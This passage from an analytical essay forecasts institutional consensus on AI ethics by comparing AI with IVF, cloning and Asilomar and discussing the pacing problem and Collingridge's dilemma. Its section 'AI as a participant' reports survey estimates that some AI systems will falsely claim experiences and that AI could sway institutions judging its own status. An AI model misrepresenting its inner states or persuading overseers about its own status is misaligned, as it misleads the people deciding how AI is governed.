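Another difference is that companies control AI. A surgeon who ignores professional ethics can lose his licence, and a hospital can lose its funding, but an engineer who trains a model faces no equivalent sanction. In AI and Faith's *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?*, the ethicist Matthew Gaudet describes how quickly medicine adopted ethical review during the 1970s, through hospital review boards and two academic centres that organised the field. Although he hopes AI can follow medicine, he finds that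 AI ethics has many centres but no leading one, and no national commission.

This affects whether people follow a position more than when an institution takes it. American IVF clinics were also private businesses, and most of the panel still ruled on IVF. The doctors and lawyers who use AI hold licences, so answers about responsibility can be enforced through their professions. An answer on building superhuman systems would need governments to enforce it or companies to follow it voluntarily.

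The choice of cases is a more awkward problem, because all five became famous through controversy. Pacemakers and insulin raised few moral objections, and nobody waited for a church to rule on them. AI is controversial enough to belong with the famous cases, which partly answers this objection. But the record also leaves out technologies that worried a few scholars and never drew a ruling. Including them would lower the base rate. The question of AI's moral status could also go without a ruling, which is partly why the adjusted estimates for it are low.

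#### AI as a participant

Unlike an embryo, AI could take part in the debate about its own status. It could help institutions deliberate by finding precedents, translating rulings and drafting in an afternoon papers that now take a secretariat months. It could also sway them. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed thought it 88% likely that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently claiming to have experiences, and 70% likely that as many would be claiming civil rights. They also expected about 14% of AI systems built for conversation to claim experiences they did not have, and some digital minds to deny experiences they did have, perhaps because companies had trained them to.

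Faster drafting would probably shorten few of the waits in the record. Institutions mostly waited for a reason to decide, and UNESCO's experts adopted nothing on cloning even when they had a draft. Persuasion by AI could matter more because it could give institutions that reason, but the five cases don't show in which direction it would push them. This possibility makes every figure for 2045 less certain.

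### Three readings of the history

AI also changes faster than committees can report on it. The World Medical Association took six years to replace its 2019 statement on AI, and the technology changed greatly in that time. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, a term in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant and others. On this view, the gap widens because technology accelerates and institutions don't.

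The record shows a pacing problem for permissions and for rules that depend on technical detail, but not in general, because many positions came within months of the event that prompted them, or before it. Who is responsible for a mistake doesn't change with each new model, so a slow committee can still get that rule right. The rule most exposed to the pacing problem is the requirement that a doctor check every output.

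The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive. American IVF fits this well, since by the time the Southern Baptists took a position on it, they could only ask for changes in how clinics worked.

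Collingridge's dilemma is hardest for those who judge a technology by its consequences, because they have to wait for the consequences. Pius XII could reject IVF twenty-two years before the first IVF birth because his objection did not depend on how the children fared. For AI, the dilemma is most serious for superhuman systems. The panel could influence that decision most easily now, when it knows least about what such systems would do and when bodies that judge by evidence can most easily justify saying nothing.

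Asilomar, which optimists cite, shows that experts can act early when they are few and the question is narrow. Biologists there agreed on precautions before any accident had happened, but they were not competing to bring products to market. The AI laboratory leaders who now want the option of a slowdown would slow down only if every serious competitor joined, a condition the biologists of 1974 did not need to set.

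The pacing problem fits the forecast for rules on clinical use, and Collingridge's dilemma fits the forecast for superhuman AI. Asilomar also gives a little hope about superhuman AI, if the companies' proposals turn into something inspectors can check.

### What would show the forecast wrong

The estimate for responsibility is the easiest to test. If the Fiqh Academy rules by the end of 2028 that a human being must answer for what AI does, consensus will have come sooner than forecast. If no fourth body has taken a position by the end of 2035, the 75% was probably too high. The forecast would fail more seriously if one of the three bodies that already agree changed its position, for example if the World Medical Association allowed an AI to take final responsibility for a diagnosis.

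The government experts on weapons finish their work at the end of 2028. If Russia and the United States have both accepted a binding protocol by then, the cloning talks were a poor guide, and the estimates for killing should at least double.

Any of three developments would count against the prediction that disagreement on moral status will be stable. A pope could soften section 99, a federal commission on AI consciousness could reach a unanimous position, or philosophers on both sides could accept a test for consciousness before seeing its results.

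Fast movement on superhuman AI would be surprising. If four of the six bodies called for a halt before 2030, or a new president appointed a commission in 2029 and gave it ninety days, that would show that AI resembles cloning more closely than this forecast allows. If the three harder questions are independent, the adjusted estimates imply only about a 3% chance of consensus on two or more of them by the end of 2035. Consensus on that many by then would mean the method itself was probably at fault.
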